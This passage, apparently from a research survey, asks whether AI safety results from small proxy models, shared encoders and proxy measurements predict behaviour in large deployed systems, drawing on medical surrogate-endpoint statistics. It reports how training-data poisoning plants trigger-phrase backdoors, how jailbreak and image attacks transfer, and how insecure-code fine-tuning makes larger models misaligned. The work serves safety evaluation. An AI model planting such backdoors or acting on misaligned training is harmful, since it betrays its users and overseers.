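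Bias in a system's output can also change while the bias measured in its encoder stays the same. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained a language model to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They measured the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the model recognised women than men in that occupation. Balancing the training data by gender lowered this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but the model's score on a version of WEAT for language models stayed at 0.22.

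When Orgad and colleagues then retrained only the model's final layer, the correlation returned to 0.70. Gender had remained almost as easy to extract from the model's internal vectors as before, and this indicated better than the WEAT score did that the improvement might not last.

Ghate and colleagues' correlations come from comparing existing models, so they can't show what would happen if a developer lowered one model's score. Katô and Miyao deliberately changed the vectors and retrained the systems, so their correlations are more informative about this, but they cover only two ways of changing the vectors. To find out whether a new edit reduces bias in a generator, a developer has to measure the generator's output before and after that edit.

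## Predicting large models from small ones

A safety team planning for next year's model has to experiment on smaller models and extrapolate. Whether this works depends mostly on how the measured effect changes with model size.

### Three ways an effect can depend on size

König and colleagues define the effect of a change a to a training recipe ψ as the average difference it makes to some outcome y:

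$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

Here y(∅) is the outcome of the unchanged recipe. For example, the change might be adding poisoned documents to the training data, and the outcome how often the model outputs gibberish. An experiment on a small proxy measures τ for a scaled-down recipe, but the researcher wants to know τ at full size.

If the effect is the same at every model size, one small experiment is enough. If it changes smoothly with size, the researcher can measure it at several sizes, fit a curve and extend it to the target model's size. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the computation.

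But some effects appear only above a certain model size. Proxies below that size will show no effect, just as they would if the effect never appeared at any size. No curve fitted to their results can distinguish the two possibilities, so small proxies can't be used to study such effects.

Some apparent thresholds come from the choice of measurement. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task. If three models get each step right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, they complete the task 0.1%, 11% and 60% of the time. The ability seems to appear suddenly when researchers measure completed tasks, even though accuracy on each step improves steadily. A researcher who measured the steps could extrapolate, but would need to know in advance which steps matter.

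### Forecasting how well a safety probe will work

Wu and Wei make the best case for small proxies. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. Base models have not yet had instruction or safety training.

The probes had six tasks: detecting false statements, agreement with a user's false claim, violations of a content policy, harmful requests, harmful requests hidden in a jailbreak prompt, and harmful requests hidden in a document that an AI agent reads. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decide the label. For instance, a question about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes was paired with a harmless version about stage money. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising a topic.

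Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An error of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

With a million labels, the error falls as a power of the model's size N, in billions of parameters:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

For the detection of false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, using a probe that reads every layer of the model. Each doubling in size multiplies the error by 2^−0.22, or 0.86. For the largest model, the formula gives

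$$E(72) = 0.15 \times 72^{-0.22} \approx 0.059$$

and the measured error was 0.056. This shows that the curve fits well, but it isn't a forecast, because Wu and Wei used all seven Qwen2.5 models to find A and α.

Their other law covers the number of labels, D:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches E(N), the lowest that a model of that size can reach. The constant B, which is 3,400 here, sets how quickly this happens. Larger models need fewer labels to reach a given error. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which is close to guessing, and 0.18 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The label law is less exact than the size law, with a typical deviation of 0.030 from the Qwen2.5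 measurements and a maximum of 0.115.

Wu and Wei tested real forecasts by fitting the laws on the smallest models in a family and predicting the error of the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Across all label counts, only 47% were within 0.02.

A tolerance of 0.02 is fairly generous when the errors are small. A forecast of 0.075 for the 72-billion-parameter model would count as accurate even though it is a third too high. Neighbouring models also tend to have similar errors, so a forecast of no change would often be close. Under a stricter test, where forecasts had to be within 25% of the measured error, the size law succeeded 72% of the time and the no-change forecast 49%.

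The law's advantage is clearer when the gap in model size is larger. The next table shows results from Wu and Wei, who used only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, up to 3 billion parameters, to predict the four larger ones. Each figure is the share of forecasts within 0.02 of the measured value, based on 11 combinations of probe and task.

| Model predicted | Size law | Assuming the same error as the 3B model |
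|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

The laws can also help a team choose between probes. A simpler probe, which reads one layer at the last word of the prompt, does better than the all-layer probe with few labels but worse with many. Wu and Wei used models of up to 14 billion parameters to predict that the two would be equally good on the 32-billion-parameter model at 9,300 labels, and the measured figure was 9,100.

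However, the constants differ between model families. Doubling a model's size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Suppose a 3-billion-parameter model in each family has an error of 0.15. At 30 billion parameters, the error would be about 0.06 at Qwen3.5's rate and 0.12 at Ministral-3's. A team therefore has to probe several sizes from the same family before it can forecast the error at the next size.

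There is less evidence about models that have had further training, as deployed models have. For the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5, a power law still described the simpler probe's error on false statements, with an α of 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the base models. Wu and Wei leave the other tasks and the all-layer probe to future work. Their jailbreak prompts came from public templates and simple encodings, so the laws may not describe a probe's error against an attacker who adapts to it.

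### Larger models that behave worse

The probe laws describe how easily a classifier can read information from a model, which was consistently easier in larger models. But larger models can behave either more or less safely than smaller ones.

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful prompts based on documented AI incidents and tested 24 models on them. The table compares the Gemma-3 family's results on these prompts with its scores on a collection of existing safety tests.

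| Gemma-3 model | Safety score, existing tests | Unsafe answers, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93.3 | 6.2% |
| 4B | 92.5 | 8.6% |
| 12B | 92.4 | 15.6% |
| 27B | 92.2 | 14.5% |

On the new prompts, the 12-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers two and a half times as often as the smallest one. The existing tests showed little of this difference. Deniz and colleagues attribute the decline in safety to a pattern they saw in answers to a separate set of adversarial prompts, where the larger model added an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full. A very small model may also look safer than it is if it tries to help but produces nothing a judge would consider harmful.

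The figure for the 27-billion-parameter model is doubtful. The table above uses a rate of safe answers of 85.5% for this model, but a comparison of two judges elsewhere in the paper lists it as 13.5%. The lower figure would make the decline with size far worse, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Gemma-3's trend is also weak evidence about other model families. On the same prompts, Qwen3.5 models with 4, 27 and 122 billion parameters all gave safe answers 98.6% to 99.1% of the time.

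Guard models, which screen requests for harmful content, can also seem to get worse as they get larger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones.

| Guard model | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
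| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% |

The larger model is less accurate overall in both families, but for LlamaGuard this depends on the mix of prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version blocks far fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless. If half of the prompts had been harmless, the two versions would have scored nearly the same, at about 60% and 61%. If 99% had been harmless, as might happen in an ordinary product, the larger model would have scored 97% and the smaller one 64%. Neither version is clearly better, because the larger one would still miss most of the harmful prompts.

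The evidence that ShieldGemma gets worse with size is stronger, because the larger model blocks fewer harmful prompts and allows only slightly more harmless ones. But the smaller model's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the wording of its instructions, which is much wider than the accuracy gap between the two models.

Size trends can also reverse from one generation of a product to the next. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, in Google's Gemini models. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.94 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.71. In version 3.0, the smaller model was more sycophantic, with Flash averaging 1.53 and Pro 1.46.

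Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so Pro and Flash are only rough stand-ins for large and small, and their training may differ too. The reversal also depends on the type of prompt. When users demanded praise and the model had no special instructions, both Pro variants of Gemini 3.0 were still more sycophantic than Flash (3.19 and 3.29 versus 2.64). All of these differences are smaller than the effect of adding a short system prompt with instructions to challenge false premises, which lowered the average score across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16.

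### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning comes closest to an effect that doesn't change with model size. An attacker publishes documents, hoping that a developer will train a model on them and that they will create a backdoor. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more data.

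Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the model to output gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size when there were 250 poisoned documents in the training data, and failed when there were 100.

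For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At the 0.1% rate assumed in earlier work, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length. The percentage of poisoned text needed falls as models get larger, but the number of documents hardly changes.

The result also held for a backdoor that makes a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data. But further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The gibberish experiments ended with pretraining, so they don't show how many such backdoors would survive in a finished product.

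Two newer experiments followed poisoned models through later training and found opposite trends. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulates an attacker who posts comments online to make models favour one of two competing entities. Before instruction training, the effect was roughly the same at every model size. Afterwards, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

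*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model output a malicious command during a computer task. In one test with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor rarely worked right after pretraining. The following table shows how often it worked before and after fine-tuning.

| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 3.1% | 2.0% |
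| 1.7B | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| 4B | 1.1% | 16.2% |

Fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective in the larger models, but it removed more of the propaganda effect from larger models than from smaller ones. The results at 4 billion parameters are uncertain, with an interval from 3.9% to 26.0%. The experiment also fixed the percentage of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned documents, so the larger models may have been trained on more of them. Still, anyone who tested only the pretrained models would have expected the 4-billion-parameter model to be no more vulnerable than the smallest one.

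### Adversarial training and steering vectors

Developers can adversarially train a language model by finding prompts that defeat it and training it to handle them. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger models need fewer of these prompts but more computation to reach the same robustness. Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably more robust.

In the same experiments, attacks succeeded more often when attackers and defenders both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so an experiment on small models would tend to overstate it. Extrapolating to much larger models is less certain, because how much larger size protected a model also depended on the task.

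*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation an attacker needs to break Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacks on the larger models took more computation, but the models did not become correspondingly harder to jailbreak, and the benefit of size varied between types of attack. Part of the increase arises because larger models take more computation to run, so it is weak evidence that their refusals have improved.

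The research on steering vectors shows how easily a size trend can come from the method of measurement. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that researchers add while the model is running, for example to make it refuse more or fewer requests. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering gets weaker as models grow. It fits the largest effect y to the number of parameters x, in billions:

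$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

This gives 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. But the formula has three constants, and the experiment covered only three models. Such a formula can fit almost any three results that fall and then level off, so the good fit is no reason to trust its prediction for a fourth model.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in the Pythia family. Of the 23 concepts tested, researchers could steer 5 in the 160-million-parameter model and 9 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, and the average effect more than tripled. Both measures levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters.

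*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) suggests why such results may disagree. Across five sizes of Qwen3, adding a steering vector at the same nominal strength moved the activations by 12% to 27% of their length, with no clear relation to model size, so the models were in effect steered by different amounts. In controlled comparisons with the same concepts and the same measure of success, the researchers found no significant trend with size. Five models are too few to rule out a modest trend, but the trend in the raw numbers was probably an artefact.

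### Misalignment that appears mainly in the largest models

Emergent misalignment comes closest to an effect with a size threshold. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. "Emergent" refers to this spread, not to model size.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version in two runs with different random seeds.

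| Model | Size | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Seven other models | 4B to 120B | no effect | no effect |

Only the first two models had a statistically significant gap in both runs. The next three had a significant gap only in the second run. Across all 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. A researcher who could test only small models would probably have concluded that training on insecure code is harmless.

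Extrapolating from smaller models could even have predicted the wrong trend. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant.

Whether size itself causes the difference is less clear. The two consistently affected models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, are both mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Schreiber and Goldstein count all the parameters, but DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only about 37 billion at once and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, both fewer than Llama-3.1-70B. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is the same size as the finished version but was affected less consistently, so later training seems to matter as well.

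Any threshold also depends on the training data. In work by Chua and colleagues that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, training on insecure code did not misalign Qwen3-32B, but training on harmful medical advice made about 42% of its answers misaligned. After the medical training, between 0% and 9% of the 8-billion-parameter version's answers were misaligned. A proxy too small to show the problem with one dataset may show it clearly with another.

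The length of training matters too. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment after 8 of about 40 training steps, although it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base were still unaffected at steps 28 and 32 in the runs where they later became misaligned. If smaller models take longer to become misaligned, some of the seven unaffected models might have become misaligned with more training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model for only one pass through the data, so their results can't rule this out.

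### Why laws fail across training recipes

A law fitted within one model family has model size as its only variable. The rest of the recipe, including the data, architecture and later training, affects the result only through the fitted constants. Since the recipe was the same for every model in the fit, the law can't predict the effect of changing it.

In Wu and Wei's label law, the constant B is 3,400 for Qwen2.5 but only 400 for Qwen3.5, a later family from the same developer. Suppose a team used the older constant to plan a probe for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. It would expect 1,000 labels to leave 53% of the possible improvement still to come, whereas the newer constant gives 12%. Even with the right form of the law, the team would plan to collect about 8,500 labels to reach that 12%, when 1,000 would be enough.

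König and colleagues cite several reports that even the familiar scaling laws for a language model's prediction error hold only while the mix of pretraining data stays the same. Developers also use small models to decide which data to train on, and that choice can become unreliable when other training settings change. The ranking of safety methods can also shift, as when two unlearning methods performed alike on four sizes of Qwen2.5 but very differently on a Llama model.

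Models sold under one name may also be trained differently. A developer might train the smallest version to imitate a larger one, or give it different safety training. A trend across such models reflects both their size and these training choices, so it can disappear or reverse when the developer changes the training. This could explain the reversal between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0, although Google hasn't published enough about their training for anyone to check.

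A company can deal with some of this by training a new series of small models whenever it changes its recipe. Outside researchers usually can't, because they don't know the recipe of a leading commercial model and have no smaller models built from it. They have to use open models from other developers, which differ from the commercial model in recipe as well as size. When attack strings computed on small open models failed on GPT-5, for example, either difference could have been the cause.

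## Which surrogate results should count as evidence

Besides using a different model, researchers may replace the intervention or the outcome they measure with one that is easier to study. König and colleagues sort these substitutions by how they can mislead, using four types of validity from the social sciences.

Suppose a study finds that a robust encoder halves the success rate of attacks on LLaVA. Its statistical validity depends on whether the result would hold up with more images. Its internal validity depends on whether the encoder's robustness caused the drop, rather than another difference, such as its larger size. Its external validity depends on whether the same kind of encoder would also protect the system of interest, such as Qwen3-VL. Its construct validity depends on whether it measured the right thing; wrong captions may be a poor measure if the question was about dangerous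 driving decisions.

### What a surrogate replaces

Let τ(a, y; ψ) be the effect of a change a on an outcome y when developers train a model by recipe ψ. A proxy model uses a scaled-down recipe ψ′, a proxy treatment is a cheaper change a′, and a proxy outcome is a cheaper measurement y′. König and colleagues count each of these as valid if its effect equals the one the researcher wants to know:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi') = \tau(a, y; \psi), \qquad \tau(a', y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi), \qquad \tau(a, y'; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi)$$

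Proxy models mainly threaten external validity, because the effect may differ at full size. Proxy treatments and outcomes mainly threaten construct validity, because a researcher can measure a real effect on the right model and still answer the wrong question, for example by using fine-tuning as a proxy for pretraining.

Proxy outcomes can fail in the cases where they matter most. König and colleagues cite evidence that methods for estimating a benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark fail for the most capable models. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) warns developers not to treat a compressed model's good quality scores as a substitute for safety testing.

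The framework is about training recipes, and CLIP is not a scaled-down ChatGPT. But the same distinctions help with encoders:

| Surrogate | What it replaces | Main threat | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small proxy | the model | external validity | emergent misalignment, mostly absent from small models |
| Fine-tuning | the treatment | construct validity | unlearning invented authors in TOFU |
| Shared encoder | the outcome | construct validity | TeCoA's accuracy on perturbed ImageNet pictures |
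| Independent encoder | the model and the outcome | both | the watch picture computed on CLIP |

A test on an encoder that the target system also uses examines part of the target, so the main risk is that the encoder's score doesn't reflect the system's answers. Testing an independent encoder adds the risk that the target's encoder behaves differently.

Researchers can avoid surrogates by comparing existing products, but then they can't control how the models differ. Newer models tend to have both newer architectures and training data better suited to benchmark tasks, so it is hard to tell which improved the scores. The drop in M-Attack's success between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is hard to explain for the same reason.

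### Why small experiments can't show that they extrapolate

A correct forecast, like many of Wu and Wei's for safety probes, shows that a law works up to the largest model tested. If the target model is larger, results from the smaller models don't show whether the law holds at that size. According to König and colleagues, only experiments at a larger scale can settle that. They also point out that calling a pattern a "scaling law" usually means claiming that it extrapolates, which is still in doubt.

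Not every new result needs its own full-size experiment. König and colleagues expect a field to learn over time which outcomes extrapolate well. Researchers have checked scaling laws for a language model's prediction error often enough to trust them in familiar conditions. They have much less experience with scaling laws for refusals or backdoors.

Some surrogate results are easier to check on the target system than others. Anyone with an account can upload an altered picture to ChatGPT, but very few groups can pretrain a frontier model twice, once with 250 poisoned documents and once without. Testing only on surrogates is therefore harder to justify in a study of altered-picture attacks than in a study of pretraining.

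The equations above are also stricter than most users need. A change in cosine similarity can't equal a change in a caption score, because the two have different units. It would be enough for one to reliably predict the other, and medical statisticians have worked on that problem for decades.

### Medicine's tests for surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as a heart attack. Relying on a bad surrogate can lead to patients' deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration approved encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but both drugs turned out to be harmful.

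Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. In the form that later statisticians gave his criteria, Z must affect both S and T, S must help to predict T, and

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

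where f is a probability distribution. Once a doctor knows the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment the patient received must add nothing to the prediction.

The equation fails if a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Similarly, a robustness score for CLIP's image encoder might be useful for comparing robust encoders but not for comparing ways to train refusals.

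Even among robust encoders, an encoder's score can fail to predict how well a generative system will perform. TeCoA-4 did better than FARE-4 on perturbed ImageNet pictures but worse on LLaVA's captions, so predicting caption performance from the ImageNet score would also require knowing which method the developer had used.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates this good, and his criteria are awkward to apply. They require showing that the treatment affects the true outcome, but a researcher who has already shown this has little need for a surrogate. An ordinary significance test also can't confirm the equation, because failing to find a remaining effect of treatment doesn't prove that there is none.

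Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, looked across many trials instead. If a_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and b_i its effect on the true outcome, the simplest version of their measure is

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, b)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

It equals 1 if the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. They also measure how well the surrogate predicts the outcome for individual patients, and want both values to be high.

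For ovarian cancer, the time until the disease progressed was an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.94. For an eye disease, a treatment's effect on vision after six months predicted its effect after a year with an R² of only 0.69. The researchers judged this surrogate unreliable, even though it was the same measurement taken six months earlier.

Even when the link between a surrogate and survival is strong, with an R² of 0.94, predictions for a single group of patients can be imprecise. Buyse and colleagues list predicted effects on survival for eight groups in the cancer data, and none differs significantly from zero. For the largest group, with 274 patients, the predicted effect on a logarithmic scale was 0.17, close to the 0.14 that the trial found, but the standard error was 0.13. The group was too small to measure the effect on the surrogate precisely.

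Schultzberg (2026) applies this approach to AI products in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* He proves that Prentice's condition can hold within every experiment even if effects on the surrogate don't predict effects on the outcome across experiments. Suppose two changes to a chatbot each raise a test score by 10 points, but each point makes users more satisfied after one change and less satisfied after the other. The score could fully explain satisfaction in both experiments, but we couldn't use a 10-point rise in a third to predict whether users will be more satisfied.

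### Eight defences and a ninth

Suppose a team has tested eight defences both on an encoder and in the full system. The invented figures below show how many percentage points each defence cut from the attack success rate. A negative number means attacks succeeded more often with the defence.

| Defence | Cut on the encoder | Cut in the full system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 10 | −3 |
| C | 15 | 10 |
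| D | 20 | 6 |
| E | 25 | 18 |
| F | 30 | 9 |
| G | 35 | 24 |
| H | 40 | 22 |

The correlation is 0.86, and the two effects have the same sign for seven of the eight defences. But every defence helped on the encoder, so a team that skipped the encoder test and assumed every defence works would also have been right about seven. The test is more useful for ranking, since it picks the better of two defences in 23 of 28 pairs.

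A ninth defence now cuts attack success on the encoder by 20 points. The best-fitting line through the eight results is

$$\hat y = -4.2 + 0.68x$$

which predicts a cut of 9.3 points in the full system. The 95% prediction interval is

$$\hat y_0 \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}} = 9.3 \pm 2.45 \times 5.26 \times 1.06 = 9.3 \pm 13.7$$

Here, s is the typical distance of the results from the line, and t comes from a standard table for eight results. The ninth defence might do anything from cutting attack success by 23 points to raising it by 4.

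More data would narrow the interval only so far. Even if the team knew the line exactly, the same scatter around it would leave an interval from about −1 to 20. With a correlation of r, the scatter around the line is √(1 − r²) of the original spread, or 51% when r is 0.86. A strong correlation across the defences can therefore still leave a large error in the prediction for any one of them.

A correlation of 0.86 would count as high in medicine. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of surrogates for survival in cancer trials. Only 23% had a correlation of at least 0.85 between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival, and 52% had a correlation of 0.7 or less.

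The team can still act on a large enough effect. Medical statisticians use the term "surrogate threshold effect" for the smallest surrogate effect that predicts a real benefit. In this example it is about 27 points, where the lower end of the interval rises above zero. But the interval also assumes that the ninth defence resembles the other eight. Buyse and colleagues call the same assumption about a new medical treatment a "leap of faith". If the eight were all robust encoders and the ninth is a filter on uploaded pictures, the team may learn very little from the old scatter.

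So far the example has treated the measured effects as exact, but noise can make a good surrogate look bad. In one of Schultzberg's illustrations, the true R² is 0.6, but 20% of the variance in the measured surrogate effects and 50% of the variance in the measured outcome effects is noise. The observed R² would be about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Researchers can correct for this if they report the uncertainty of each effect.

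Collecting more answers can't correct for a biased judge. Suppose a defence lowers the true rate of unsafe answers from 20% to 15%, but the judge detects half of the unsafe answers before the defence and 80% afterwards. The measured rate then rises from 10% to 12%, so the defence appears harmful.

### What a successful or failed attack proves

An attacker needs only one input that works. If a researcher uses CLIP to compute a picture that fools ChatGPT, then ChatGPT has a weakness, however poorly CLIP resembles OpenAI's encoder. This argument is strong as long as the researcher knows what the target would have done without the attack, a comparison that the chest X-ray experiment lacked.

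Even then, one success doesn't show how often a new picture or string will work, as the dispute over text suffixes made clear.

A failed transfer is much weaker evidence than a successful one. M-Attack-V2 succeeds against GPT-6 Astra more than half the time, but a team that had tried only AttackVLM might have concluded that the model was robust.

It would be too strong to say that failures are worthless, though. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a target is vulnerable. If its attack works on 90% of vulnerable targets and fails on this one, the chance falls to

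$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

If an attack works on only 10% of vulnerable targets, its failure lowers the chance that a target is vulnerable only from 50% to 47%. The team can get some idea of an attack's strength from its record on other systems. M-Attack works on most pictures against other companies' current models, so its much lower success rate on GPT-6 Astra is evidence that this model differs in some way. The team learns little when AttackVLM fails, because it fails on almost every system.

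### Zero successes in 30 tries

Suppose a researcher sends 30 altered pictures to a target and none works. If the true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

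Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If an attack fails in all 30 tries, the rule gives a 95% upper limit of 10% on its success rate (the exact figure is 9.5%). At a 10% success rate, 20 independent tries would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 failures in a row.

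The tries in a transfer study are often not independent. If the 30 tries were ten pictures sent to three versions of a model that always respond alike, they count as only ten, and the limit rises to 26%. Schaeffer and colleagues reported failures to transfer image jailbreaks across more than 40 models, but most of those models came from one suite and shared parts.

Models from different companies can also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. The rate was 97% for a vision-language model from Meta and a related text-only model. It was more than 99% for a model from Google and one from the company Writer, though the researchers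 knew of no public link between them.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but the difference was only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found correlated errors in numerical estimates across 15 small models, and the errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families. Picking one model from each company therefore doesn't guarantee independent tests.

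*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Averaging k forecasts whose errors have a correlation of ρ reduces the noise as much as averaging this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2$$

These are errors on ordinary questions and forecasts. Responses to attacks may be more or less strongly correlated, so the figure of 1.2 doesn't apply directly to a transfer test, but it shows how little a second and third model can add.

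Even if many independent attacks fail, the strength of the evidence depends on which attacks the researcher tried. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets two requirements besides a large enough sample: the test inputs must represent what the system will receive in use, and the system's robustness must extend beyond the inputs tested. Thousands of failed images from one old attack would meet neither requirement if real attackers use a new one.

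### What a defence's result on the encoder proves

A defence that fails on a shared encoder will probably fail in the full system too. If an attacker can still move the encoder's vectors almost anywhere, the language model receives only the wrong vectors. One result that supports this argument is that adversarial training of LLaVA couldn't make up for a weak encoder.

A defence's failure in an encoder test is only a reason for doubt, and a full-system test can remove that doubt. Many attacks on LLaVA's own encoder never changed its captions. The encoder test may also measure the wrong thing, as the conflicting results for SFID suggest. The doubt should be strongest when the defence was supposed to work through the encoder and the test measured the same vectors that the rest of the system uses.

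A defence that succeeds on the encoder still needs an end-to-end test because attacks may reach the model by other routes. LLaVA with a robust encoder became vulnerable again when it also used plain CLIP. After researchers removed a concept from CLIP, Flux still received the unedited prompt through T5. Harmful text in a picture is a problem even when the encoder reads it correctly.

In principle, a proof could replace the end-to-end test, but Farashah and colleagues' bound is probably too loose for that in practice.

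With an independent surrogate, the developer usually has to rebuild the defence for the target, so success on the surrogate shows at most that the method is promising. The ranking of methods also has to be retested on the target because it can reverse, as UCE's did between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.

### What a study should report

Medicine has a checklist for trials that use surrogates. Manyara and colleagues ask researchers to state in the abstract that the main outcome is a surrogate, and to name the outcome it replaces. In the paper itself, researchers should give evidence that the surrogate is valid for the treatment and disease being studied, or state that there is none, and explain any plans to check the result on the real outcome. Of 109 trials from 2005 and 2006 with a surrogate as the main outcome, only 34% discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

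An AI safety study could meet a similar standard in a few lines. The table applies six items to one attack and one defence.

| Item | M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | FARE-4 in LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of surrogate | independent (four CLIP encoders) | shared (LLaVA's vision encoder) |
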